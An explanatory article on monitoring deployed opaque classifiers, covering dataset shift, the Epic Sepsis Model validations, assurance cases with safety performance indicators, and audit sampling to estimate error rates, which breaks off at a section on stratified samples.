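# Ongoing assurance and monitoring of deployed opaque classifiers

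## Opaque classifiers and why a release test goes out of date

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam for emails, or normal and abnormal for chest X-rays. It is opaque when the people who rely on it cannot read or understand its inner workings, and so have to judge it by its inputs, outputs and scores. Before release, the developer or a user normally tests the classifier on cases whose correct class they know. The result supports an assurance claim, which is a statement, backed by evidence, that the classifier is good enough for a stated use under stated conditions. An assurance case sets out the whole argument from evidence to claim. After release, the conditions change because patients, equipment, record systems and the model itself change. Ongoing assurance means checking whether the claim still holds and deciding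 what to do when it does not.

### From input to class

Most classifiers turn the input into a score, often a number between 0 and 1, and then compare the score with a threshold. An X-ray that scores 0.7 counts as abnormal if the threshold is 0.5 and as normal if it is 0.8. The choice of threshold depends on which mistakes the user would rather risk, and the user can often change it without changing the model.

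A classifier can be opaque for several reasons. One is complexity. A deep neural network may hold millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from them why a particular image scored 0.7. A supplier's secrecy can make even a simple model opaque. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff in US hospitals about patients who may be developing sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), was a penalised logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of patient data. A statistician who had the weights could follow how it worked. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that researchers worried about its opacity as a proprietary product, while the company replied that its customers had "complete transparency" into it. Opacity therefore depends partly on who is examining the model. Finally, a user may only be able to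 query the model, by sending an image to the supplier's server and getting back a class and perhaps a score. The supplier can then replace the model without the user noticing.

### What the release test measures

Suppose a hospital uses an opaque classifier to sort 1,000 chest X-rays a day, marking 600 as normal and 400 as abnormal. The classifier's release test used 2,000 images with true labels. A true label is the correct class of an image, as settled by an expert, a later outcome or another accepted standard. The classifier made 120 errors in the test, an error rate of 6%.

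A false positive is a normal image marked as abnormal, which takes up a radiologist's time. A false negative is an abnormal image marked as normal, which may delay treatment. Suppose the test set held 800 abnormal and 1,200 normal images, and the classifier made 60 errors of each kind. It would have missed 7.5% of the abnormal images and raised a false alarm on 5% of the normal ones. A classifier with 110 false negatives and 10 false positives would have the same 6% error rate but be far more dangerous.

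Risk is the more general measure. The user attaches a loss to each outcome, and the risk is the expected loss over a population. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) write it as R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where f is the classifier, X an input, Y its true label and ℓ the loss. If every error has a loss of 1, the risk is the error rate. If a false negative has a loss of 1 and a false positive 0.2, the risk in the X-ray test is (60 × 1 + 60 × 0.2) / 2,000, or 0.036.

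Scores meant as probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the images that score about 0.8 turn out to be abnormal. A model can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated, because halving well-calibrated scores makes the probabilities wrong without changing the ranking.

The 6% is an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 7%. Another 2,000 images from the same pool would have produced a slightly different count, and the interval accounts only for that variation. It does not widen as the months pass. As Podkopaev and Ramdas point out, it applies to future images only if they come independently from the same distribution as the test images.

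A change of location can break the condition as easily as the passage of time. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, of which 81% were less accurate on external data. Nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUC. AUC (also written AUROC) is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

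### How the conditions change

The joint distribution P(x, y) describes how often each image x occurs with each true label y. It factors as P(x)P(y|x) or P(y)P(x|y), and shifts are usually named according to which factor changes. Two other kinds of change occur in the systems around the data.

| Change | What moves | Example in the X-ray service |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs, P(x); the relation between input and true label, P(y\|x), stays | A new ward sends more bedside images |
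| Label shift | The frequency of the classes, P(y); the look of each class, P(x\|y), stays | Abnormal images rise from 40% to 60%, with the same mix of findings |
| Concept shift | The relation between input and true label, P(y\|x) | Radiologists start to count small healed scars as abnormal |
| Data-pipeline fault | The data on their way to the classifier | A software update inverts black and white |
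| Changed model | The classifier or its threshold | The supplier installs a new version overnight |

Covariate shift can raise the error rate even if the classifier handles each kind of image as well as before. Suppose that a quarter of the test images came from portable machines at the bedside, and that the classifier errs on 12% of those and 4% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 6%. If the bedside share grows to a half, the error rate rises to 8%, or 80 wrong answers a day instead of 60. If the share falls to a tenth, the rate drops to 4.8%. An average can also hide a high error rate on one kind of image, as the 6% does here for bedside images. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) raises this danger for subgroups of patients.

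Users can cause this sort of shift themselves. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, a model for predicting suicidal behaviour had a median "number needed to screen" of 19, meaning staff had to screen 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the hospital began applying the model to a much broader population, and the figure rose to 136. Among the original kind of patients it was 22, according to *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022).

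Label shift fits diagnosis well because diseases cause symptoms and what appears in images. Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use a pneumonia outbreak as their example. A cough is normally weak evidence of pneumonia, but it is much stronger evidence during an outbreak, even though pneumonia is just as likely to cause a cough as before. So under label shift, the change in P(y) also changes P(y|x).

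Pure cases are probably rare. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that an epidemic can change how common a disease is while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms. In the X-ray service, an outbreak would also raise the share of pneumonia among the abnormal images, so the "abnormal" class would look different. Writers also use the terms differently. Dolin and colleagues list changes in outcome prevalence among the causes of concept drift, which most writers on label shift would not. The terms are still useful because the remedy depends on the cause, as *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) argues for X-rays, mammograms and retinal images. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, suggest recalibrating a model when disease incidence changes, whereas a new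 definition of the disease will probably require retraining or redesign.

In a pipeline fault, the data reaching the model changes even though the patients have not. Finlayson and colleagues describe routine updates to electronic health records that alter the definition of a variable, so that the model receives a number with the same name but a new meaning. They also mention the move from ICD-9 to ICD-10, two editions of the international code list for diagnoses. The right response to an accidental error of this kind is to repair the data feed, not to retrain the model on faulty data. If the model itself changes, the release test results apply to a version that is no longer in use, even if the data is stable. Moving the threshold also puts the error figures from the release test out of date, even if every score stays the same.

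### Harmful and benign shifts

Most of these changes happen all the time and many do no damage. For raising an alarm, Podkopaev and Ramdas argue, the useful line runs between harmful and benign shifts and not between covariate and label shifts. A shift is harmful if the risk on current data exceeds the reference risk by more than a tolerance fixed in advance:

R(now) > R(reference) + tolerance.

Any other shift is benign, including one that lowers the risk. In one of their illustrations, two classes form round, well-separated clouds of points. The share of one class falls from 70% to 30%, a drastic label shift. A boundary halfway between the clouds misclassifies about 2.3% of each class, so the overall error rate is the same at any mix. A test for change in the data would correctly detect this shift, but an alarm would be unnecessary.

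Whether a shift is harmful also depends on the loss. Suppose the share of abnormal images in the X-ray service rises from 40% to 60%, while the miss rate stays at 7.5% and the false-alarm rate at 5%. Daily errors rise from 60 to 65. If risk is measured by error rate, it rises by half a percentage point, and the shift is benign under any tolerance of at least that size. But false negatives rise from 30 a day to 45, and 10.6% of the images marked as normal are now abnormal, up from 5%. Under the loss that weighs a false negative five times as heavily as a false positive, the risk rises from 0.036 to 0.049, an increase of more than a third.

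Published figures need the same care. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* (2022) describes a real system similar to the one in the X-ray example. Its F1 score fell from 0.831 in the training setting to 0.653 at a hospital. F1 combines the share of abnormal images that the model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Only 27.9% of the hospital's images were abnormal, compared with 48.4% of the training data, and F1 tends to fall when abnormal images become rarer, even if the model's accuracy on each class stays the same. The model also had real gaps, as many of the cases it missed were rib or collarbone fractures, which made up 0.46% of the training examples.

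A model for predicting denied insurance claims shows the effect of prevalence more clearly. In *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* (2026), the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on prevalence, fell from 0.881 over the first month to 0.777 over twelve months, while the share of denied claims fell from 44.8% to 33.0%. AUC, which does not depend on prevalence, fell by only 0.035. AUC can also hold steady while another measure of error gets worse. A hospital-admission model in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) had an AUC of 0.860 in training and 0.875 over a six-year simulation, yet its average daily error in the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Whether that model had degraded depends on whether it is judged by AUC or by its bed forecasts.

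### Evidence that models age

The most quoted figure on model ageing comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022). In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, they paired 32 datasets with four standard kinds of model and found degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs. For each pair, they ran 20,000 simulated deployments. In each simulation, they trained a model on one year of data, let a random length of time pass, and divided the model's mean squared error on the later data by its error on test data from the time of training. A ratio near 1 meant that the error had barely changed. They plotted this ratio against the model's age and looked for a gradual rise, a sudden jump after a long stable period, or a widening spread of errors around a steady median. They gave no numerical cut-off for counting a pair as degraded. The paper also reports the probability that the error stays below double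 its starting value, but this measure did not define the 91%.

The 91% figure does not predict whether any one classifier will deteriorate. All four models were regression models, which predict quantities such as tomorrow's temperature, not classifiers. Of the 32 datasets, 15 concerned flight delays at US airports and 11 concerned share prices, so two domains supply most of the pairs. The figure also counts pairs regardless of how much harm the deterioration would do. Some models stayed accurate for several years, and on one dataset a neural network broke down after a year while a linear model remained accurate. In *High Time for Pathology AI*, Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) sensibly conclude that degradation in their field is a risk rather than a certainty, and that the 91% does not estimate how many pathology tools will degrade.

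Vela and colleagues make the stronger claim that drift in the data cannot by itself explain ageing, which goes too far if taken literally. The expected loss of a frozen model depends only on the joint distribution of inputs and true labels, so a lasting rise means that this distribution has changed. In their experiment, errors grew even though they had picked datasets without abrupt changes in the quantity to predict. This supports the more practical conclusion that the change can be invisible in the plots people normally look at, and that its effect depends heavily on the model.

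*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems in use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody altered the models or their thresholds. All four drifted from their validation results, and calibration usually deteriorated first. The sepsis prediction system had an AUC of 0.80 at validation, 0.79 in the first six months of use and 0.75 after that. Over the same periods, its calibration slope, which should be close to 1 and falls below it when predicted risks are too extreme, went from 0.99 to 0.86 and then to 0.69. Missing and late input data were more closely associated with the loss of calibration than changes in patient demographics were. The sample is small and the association may not be causal, but the pattern suggests that pipeline faults may be at least as worrying as the population shifts that get most of the attention.

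### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known case of a release figure that later testing did not reproduce concerns a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, which has since revised the model. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on the records of 27,697 adults with 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019, and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations (7%). The model produced a score every 15 minutes, and at a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, it raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). About 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis.

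Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and had skipped the tuning that should come before live use. A higher threshold would have cut false alarms, but it could only have increased the number of missed cases, and it would not have changed the AUC. Epic also pointed to 183 patients whom the model would probably have caught and clinicians might otherwise have missed. The researchers reported the same 183 patients, who made up 7% of the sepsis cases. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, or about 38 for each of these patients. Whether that ratio is acceptable depends on how much staff time an alert takes.

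The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came largely from differences in the true labels, and is not evidence of decay over time. In IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Michigan researcher Karandeep Singh said that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal agencies and left out alerts that came after treatment had begun. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in other outside validations of the first version, so the Michigan result was not an outlier, but it does not settle how accurate the model is.

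A shift over time came in spring 2020. Michigan switched the alerts off in April after nurses complained of too many. Finlayson and colleagues say the COVID-19 pandemic had altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be a concept shift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The daily share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%, and the number of alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share rose partly because hospitals had cancelled routine operations, leaving a sicker group of patients. The study shows a clear shift but did not measure accuracy, so whether the shift raised the risk is unknown.

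Epic released a second version in 2022, a different type of model (an ensemble of decision trees) that hospitals can fit to their own data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, so most alerts were still false. That threshold was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could have got very different results. All four sites had fitted the model to local data beforehand, so the results do not describe the product as shipped. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version and more than 100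 still used the original.

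## Turning an assurance claim into a monitoring plan

Monitoring produces measurements, and assurance uses them to judge whether a claim still holds. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define monitoring as any type of measurement, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. Alsayed (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* and objects that much AI governance ends with a report or a dashboard, with little guidance on how to respond to a bad figure.

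Suppose the X-ray hospital labels 100 new images in a month and finds six errors. The measured error rate is 6%, the same as in the release test, so a dashboard would show nothing wrong. But with so few images, the true rate could be as high as 11%, so the result cannot show that the rate is below, say, 8%. A claim that once had good support can also lapse during use. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, attributes such lapses to changes in hardware, software, calibration, human behaviour and the scope of the task. A monitoring plan links assurance to monitoring by stating in advance which measurements would count against the claim.

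### The parts of an assurance case

According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), engineers in the nuclear, defence and automotive industries have used safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety, for six decades. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into a claim that is either true or false, evidence consisting of facts such as test results, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The international standard ISO/IEC 15026 also includes explicit assumptions in its definition of an assurance case, as quoted in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026). The assumptions matter most for monitoring because they are the part that can become false while the test results stay the same.

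A small case for the X-ray classifier could read as follows:

- Claim: version 3.1 of the classifier, at a threshold of 0.5, misclassifies at most 8% of the hospital's adult chest X-rays.
- Evidence: the release test found 120 errors in 2,000 images, an error rate of 6% with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 7%.
- Argument: the 2,000 images were a random sample of the hospital's own X-rays, so the result carries over to new images while conditions stay the same.
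- Assumptions: the images, the meaning of "abnormal", the data feed and the classifier have not changed in ways that matter.

The claim names a version and a threshold because the evidence applies only to that combination. The threshold can be chosen as part of the evaluation. Resaro's *Evaluating the Performance & Robustness of an AI System* describes a test of a commercial chest X-ray classifier for a healthcare organisation in Singapore that wanted a recommended threshold as well as performance figures. The version matters because, as Lee and colleagues point out, an outside supplier may update an AI model without notice, whereas aircraft software stays frozen after certification.

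"Conditions stay the same" is too vague to check. The hospital can split it into assumptions that measurements could disprove, and give each one a limit, a checking interval and an owner. The values below are illustrative.

| Assumption | Measurement that could refute it | Limit | Interval | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier errs about as often as in the release test | Error rate in the audit sample | At most 8% | Monthly | Lead radiologist |
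| It still copes with bedside images | Error rate on bedside images in the audit sample | At most 15% | Monthly | Lead radiologist |
| The mix of images is similar | Share of images from bedside machines | At most 40% | Weekly | Imaging manager |
| "Abnormal" means what it did | Agreement with the old labels when radiologists re-read 100 test images | At least 95% | Every six months | Lead radiologist |
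| Images arrive intact | Share that fail checks of format and brightness | At most 1% | Daily | Hospital IT |
| The model and threshold are the same | Scores and classes for 50 stored images | No change | Daily | Hospital IT |

The limits should follow from the claim where possible. At the release-test error rates of 12% on bedside images and 4% on the rest, the claim would be false if more than half of the images were bedside images. Setting the limit at 40%, where the overall error rate would be 7.2%, gives the hospital a warning before that happens.

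### Safety performance indicators

The rows of this table resemble the safety performance indicators (SPIs) of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles whose most recent edition is *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) explains that a metric is an SPI only if it has a threshold and is tied to a claim in the safety case. A camera that misses 1% of objects may be good enough in one vehicle and dangerous in another, depending on the vehicle's other sensors. Smooth cornering may please passengers but have little to do with crashes. In the X-ray service, the server's response time is an SPI only if the assurance case contains a claim about urgent patients that depends on it.

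*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) adds the exposure, the length of time or number of events over which the metric applies. Without it, a single bad event is hard to interpret. If a safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres, one such incident may be the allowed one or the start of a trend, and distinguishing the two requires the history of the whole fleet. Similarly, one missed fracture does not refute a claim that allows errors on 8% of X-rays.

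UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, which count harm or failures that have already happened, from leading indicators, which give earlier warning. A rise in the share of bedside images is a leading indicator, while a count of patients harmed by a missed abnormality is a lagging one. The standard does not accept lagging indicators alone, according to Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. It also highly recommends comparing the leading indicators' predictions with later lagging data, so that engineers can correct the leading indicators.

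Ratiu and colleagues also point out that a violated SPI means, by definition, that its claim is false, but a claim can be false while its SPI remains within the limit. A large safety case also has more claims than engineers can realistically measure. They therefore propose a "meta-SPI" to detect failures that the other indicators missed. In the X-ray service, it would flag any month in which the overall error rate passed its limit while every other row of the table looked normal. The hospital would then know that the table lacks an indicator for whatever had gone wrong. This check is sensible, but it works only after the failure has become visible somewhere. A violated SPI also needs careful interpretation when the metric comes from a sample, since a few unlucky images can push the measured error rate over a limit that the true rate has not reached.

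### Setting the numbers

The choice of metric affects every other number in the plan. The error rate counts misses and false alarms equally, so the hospital could add a separate limit of 9.5% on the miss rate, which was 7.5% in the release test. In *Post deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, the Royal College of Radiologists (RCR) advises UK departments to track accuracy, consistency and reliability, as well as effects on patient care, workflow and staff roles, which no error rate measures.

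The reference set in the example is the 2,000 images from the release test, which are a fair baseline only because they came from the hospital itself. If the supplier had measured the 6% error rate elsewhere, a local rate of 9% in the first month might mean that the classifier had never achieved 6% on these patients, and the hospital could mistake this for a decline. A hospital whose supplier measured the error rate elsewhere should label a local reference set before relying on the classifier, and keep that set unchanged.

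The tolerance is two percentage points, so the plan accepts up to 80 wrong answers a day instead of 60. No statistical formula can set this tolerance, so radiologists and managers have to judge whether they can accept 20 more errors a day, of which perhaps half would be missed abnormalities. They should decide before they see the monitoring data, because people are tempted to accept a figure once they have seen it.

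Lowering the chance of a false alarm lengthens the delay in detecting a real rise in errors. Suppose the hospital accepts a 5% chance of an alarm when the true error rate is exactly 8%, and wants a 90% chance of catching a rise to 10%. The usual sample-size formula for a single test then gives about 1,700 labelled images, with an alarm if the measured rate exceeds about 9.1%. An alarm at any measured rate above 8% would be quicker, but it would go off about half the time for a classifier exactly at the limit.

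At 50 images a day, labelling 1,700 images takes five weeks. Over that time, a classifier with a 10% error rate makes about 700 more errors than the tolerance allows. Detecting a rise to 14% takes only about 220 labels, or less than five days' work. A plan should therefore state the delay together with the size of the rise, for example "five weeks for a rise to 10%". If the delay is too long, the hospital can label more images a day or accept more false alarms. Repeating the test also makes a false alarm more likely. With twelve separate checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 46%, so plans with frequent checks need the sequential tests described in a later section.

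The same sample can support the claim as well as challenge it. If the hospital labels 1,700 images and finds an error rate of 6%, the true rate is very probably below 7%, which is new evidence for the claim. The 100 images in the earlier example had the same 6% error rate but were too few to provide that support.

How often to check an assumption depends on how fast it can fail and how much work the check takes. A supplier can replace a model overnight, and comparing 50 stored scores takes almost no effort, so a daily check makes sense. The meaning of "abnormal" usually changes slowly, and re-reading 100 images takes up radiologists' time, so that check can be less frequent. RCR likewise advises fitting the frequency to the device and its use. There is no settled rule. After three workshops and a review of 87 papers, Rao and colleagues still list who should monitor, what to monitor and how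 often among the open questions. Their report is mainly about generative AI, but they consider its ideas relevant to other kinds of AI.

### When the average hides a failing subgroup

Suppose the error rate on bedside images rises from 12% to 18%, while the rate on other images stays at 4%. Bedside images are a quarter of the total, so the overall error rate is 7.5%, still within the 8% limit. But the classifier gets 45 bedside images wrong each day instead of 30, and these patients are often too ill to go to the X-ray department. The separate 15% limit for bedside images is meant to catch this increase.

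Subgroup limits are hard to check when the subgroup is small. A group that supplies 2% of the images would contribute only about 34 of the 1,700 in an audit sample, too few to detect anything but a severe failure. Each additional group also increases the chance of a false alarm. The hospital would do better to choose a few groups in advance, for clinical reasons, than to search dozens of groups for one that had a bad month.

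Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method for handling groups with very different amounts of data. It divides the operating conditions into situations, such as "rain, high wind, night", and counts successes and failures separately for each. With r successes and s failures, and no prior reason to expect either, the estimated success rate is (r + 1) / (r + s + 2). The remaining uncertainty is 2 / (r + s + 2), which shrinks as cases accumulate. If the system cannot tell which situation it is in, the method splits the observation between the possible situations. For example, if there is an 80% chance of one situation and a 20% chance of another, a failure adds 0.8 to the first situation's failure count and 0.2 to the second's. An overall estimate weights each situation by how often it occurs.

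The first test of the method used simulated data, with eight situations whose failure rates were preset. Over 5,000 cycles, the estimates converged on the true rates but remained more uncertain for rare situations. The second test used an object-detection neural network on the 10,000 driving images in a public dataset's validation set. The table shows how many of the people in those images the network detected.

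| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled figure of 0.653 looks precise but does not show how poorly the detector performs in fog. There were only 22 cases in fog, so the true share found there could be anywhere from about 10% to 44%. Even 44% is far below the average, so the detector is clearly worse in fog, although the size of the gap is uncertain. For smaller groups, the starting assumption matters more. The dataset contained one truck in fog at night, which the detector missed, yet the method estimates a success rate of 0.33. That estimate has a high uncertainty, 0.67, so no one should rely on it.

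Both tests show that the method can describe a stable classifier, but ongoing monitoring requires more. The driving images came from a fixed dataset rather than a system in use, and the method assumes a constant failure rate within each situation. Old observations count as much as new ones, so years of good results could mask a recent decline, as Herd and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital could reduce this problem by counting only recent months, but the estimate would be less certain. Each added condition also multiplies the number of situations, and the overall estimate leaves out any situation that nobody listed.

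### Assurance cases that change after release

A continuous assurance case, unlike one on paper, changes with monitoring results. Each new measurement can strengthen or weaken the claim it concerns, or reopen it for review. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that does this with labels inside the case. A claim that depends on later evidence carries a placeholder, which can specify the monitor that will supply the evidence, the condition it checks and the lowest acceptable confidence score, for example 0.95.

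For the X-ray service, the claim about bedside images would carry a placeholder that points to the monthly audit. If the error rate passed 15%, the software would mark the claim "Reopened" and attach the audit record. After a reopened claim or a change to the system, engineers would sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They would decide what to retest first based on how critical each claim is for safety and how much new evidence would cost. Once the new evidence arrived, they would close the claim and raise its version number. Reviewers could see which claims are waiting for evidence, and the hospital might not have to repeat every test after a software update.

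Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that operates before release. Their example is an imagined robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store, slows down when radiation rises and stops when the level becomes critical. They used formal verification, which checks every possible behaviour of a mathematical model, to show among other things that the robot's safety controller cannot get stuck. Their software automatically rebuilds part of the assurance case when the specifications change, but they inserted the placeholders by hand and left the monitors for future work. The example therefore gives no evidence of how often claims would reopen in practice or whether staff could keep up. Their method also starts from a kind of exact specification that an opaque classifier lacks, so the placeholders in the X-ray case would have to rely on audit samples.

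Herd and Heinemann show how to use measurements to update confidence in a claim. They divide this confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r successes and s failures, belief is r / (r + s + 2), disbelief is s / (r + s + 2), and uncertainty is the rest. In their example, a traffic cone detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106 before release, which gives a belief of 0.956. During use, a safety performance indicator (SPI) is calculated over ten video frames at a time, and a frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within range. Ten frames without a violation raise belief in the claim slightly, while violations immediately shift some of the belief to disbelief.

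Ordinary counting would respond much more slowly. Adding five successes and five failures to the original 2,440 cases would lower the success rate only from 95.7% to 95.5%, so a sudden breakdown would barely change the rate. The penalty makes the score respond faster, but the score no longer estimates how often the classifier is right. A hospital using this score would still need the plain error rate to decide whether the rise in errors exceeded its tolerance.

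The test took place in a driving simulator. Belief dropped when the detector missed several cones, probably because the cones hid one another, and recovered slowly afterwards. The simulator supplied the position of every cone, so true labels were available immediately, which is rare in a hospital. The method also treats successive groups of frames as independent, although neighbouring video frames look much alike. Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists, to avoid overreacting. Continuous assurance is thus still mostly a research programme. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda by Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, lists how to combine evidence and how to certify systems over their whole life among the open problems. The simpler version, a table of assumptions that somebody reviews every month, requires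 none of this software.

### The objection that assurance cases confirm themselves

Critics worry that assurance cases turn into paperwork. The people who write the case usually want the system in use, so they look for evidence that supports the claim and stop when they have enough. *CoDefeater* (2024) cites the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, as an example of this confirmation bias. According to Risktec (2018), a consultancy, the official review of the crash recommended keeping safety cases but making them more focused and proportionate, writing them in-house, and renaming them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would begin by assuming safety.

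Supporters of assurance cases acknowledge the danger of confirmation bias. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls it a natural concern and notes that outside reviewers are a good defence but tend to arrive late. It proposes making the search for objections part of the case. Authors should look for defeaters, specific reasons why a claim might be false, and document how they dealt with each one. They can also write a counter-case, which argues that the main claim is false. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) cites several reports of engineers using defeaters on real systems.

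An obvious defeater in the X-ray case is that radiologists who see the classifier's answer before labelling an image may tend to agree with it, which would make the audit understate the error rate. The hospital can address this by having radiologists label some images without seeing the answer. Until it does, the 8% limit in the first row of the table offers less protection than it appears to.

Recording defeaters can also become a formality. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make a case look more rigorous than it is, and of numerical confidence scores that the case's authors can manipulate. It recommends recording the reason for each objection, especially when the authors dismiss it, so that reviewers can check the reasoning. A monitoring plan adds a stronger safeguard, because a limit fixed in advance can produce a result the authors did not want.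 It is weaker if the same people choose the metric, set the limit and own the measurement. In the table above, the lead radiologist owns three of the six rows, including both error rates, so somebody outside the department should review those limits and the labels behind them.

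## Getting true labels for new inputs

Most limits in a monitoring plan depend on an audit sample, the new inputs that experts label to measure the classifier's current errors. The X-ray hospital cannot label all 1,000 images a day, and the images it chooses determine what the audit can measure. Automatic checks can instead guess whether an answer is right. Guerriero's thesis, *Operational Accuracy Assessment of CNN-Based Image Classifiers* (2022), found that human labelling of sampled images cost more than such checks but gave estimates closer to the actual accuracy. A later section describes how a few true labels can correct many machine-made ones.

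### Simple random samples

In a simple random sample, every image has the same chance of selection. The estimated error rate is the share of errors in the sample:

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ zᵢ,

where n is the number of sampled images and zᵢ is 1 if the classifier got image i wrong and 0 if it got it right. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated samples equals the true error rate, however good or bad the classifier's scores are. The drawback is waste. At an error rate of 6%, 94 of every 100 labels go to images that the classifier got right.

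Sometimes an audit finds no errors at all. Suppose radiologists read 300 randomly chosen images that the classifier marked as normal, and all 300 are normal. The estimated miss rate is zero, but the true rate need not be. If a share p of the images marked normal are really abnormal, the chance that one random image is not a miss is 1 − p, and the chance of 300 in a row without a miss is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

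(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is close to 3/n for any sample of n images without a miss, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An upper limit of 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 images without a miss. One miss in the sample of 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

This miss rate is the share of images marked normal that are abnormal, not the share of abnormal images that the classifier misses. It was 5% in the release test, so 300 images marked normal would contain about 15 misses. An audit could plausibly find none only if the hospital set a more cautious threshold, so that the classifier marked an image normal only when its score was very low.

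In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) discuss letting AI report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, which UK rules do not yet allow. Once radiologists stop reading these images, the hospital loses its usual discrepancy audits, so Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists report a random selection of the images that the AI called normal. They doubt that incident reports could replace this check, since staff report few problems with medical devices.

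They give no sample size, but the figures they cite allow a rough calculation. In some studies, AI caught more than 99% of abnormal X-rays at such cautious thresholds, but correctly cleared only 28% to 67% of the normal ones. With 400 abnormal and 600 normal images a day, a system that caught 99% and cleared 67% would mark 406 images as normal, of which four, or about 1%, would be misses. Auditing 300 of the images marked normal without finding a miss would just about confirm the performance reported in the studies, and would take six days at 50 labels a day. The images have to be selected at random, because radiologists who audit whatever is on the screen during a quiet afternoon may never see the images taken at night.

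### Stratified samples

A stratified sample divides the images into groups, called strata, and draws a set number from each. The strata can be subgroups, such as bedside images, or ranges of the classifier's score. The estimate weights each stratum's error rate by its share of all images:

θ̂ = Σ wⱼ θ̂ⱼ.

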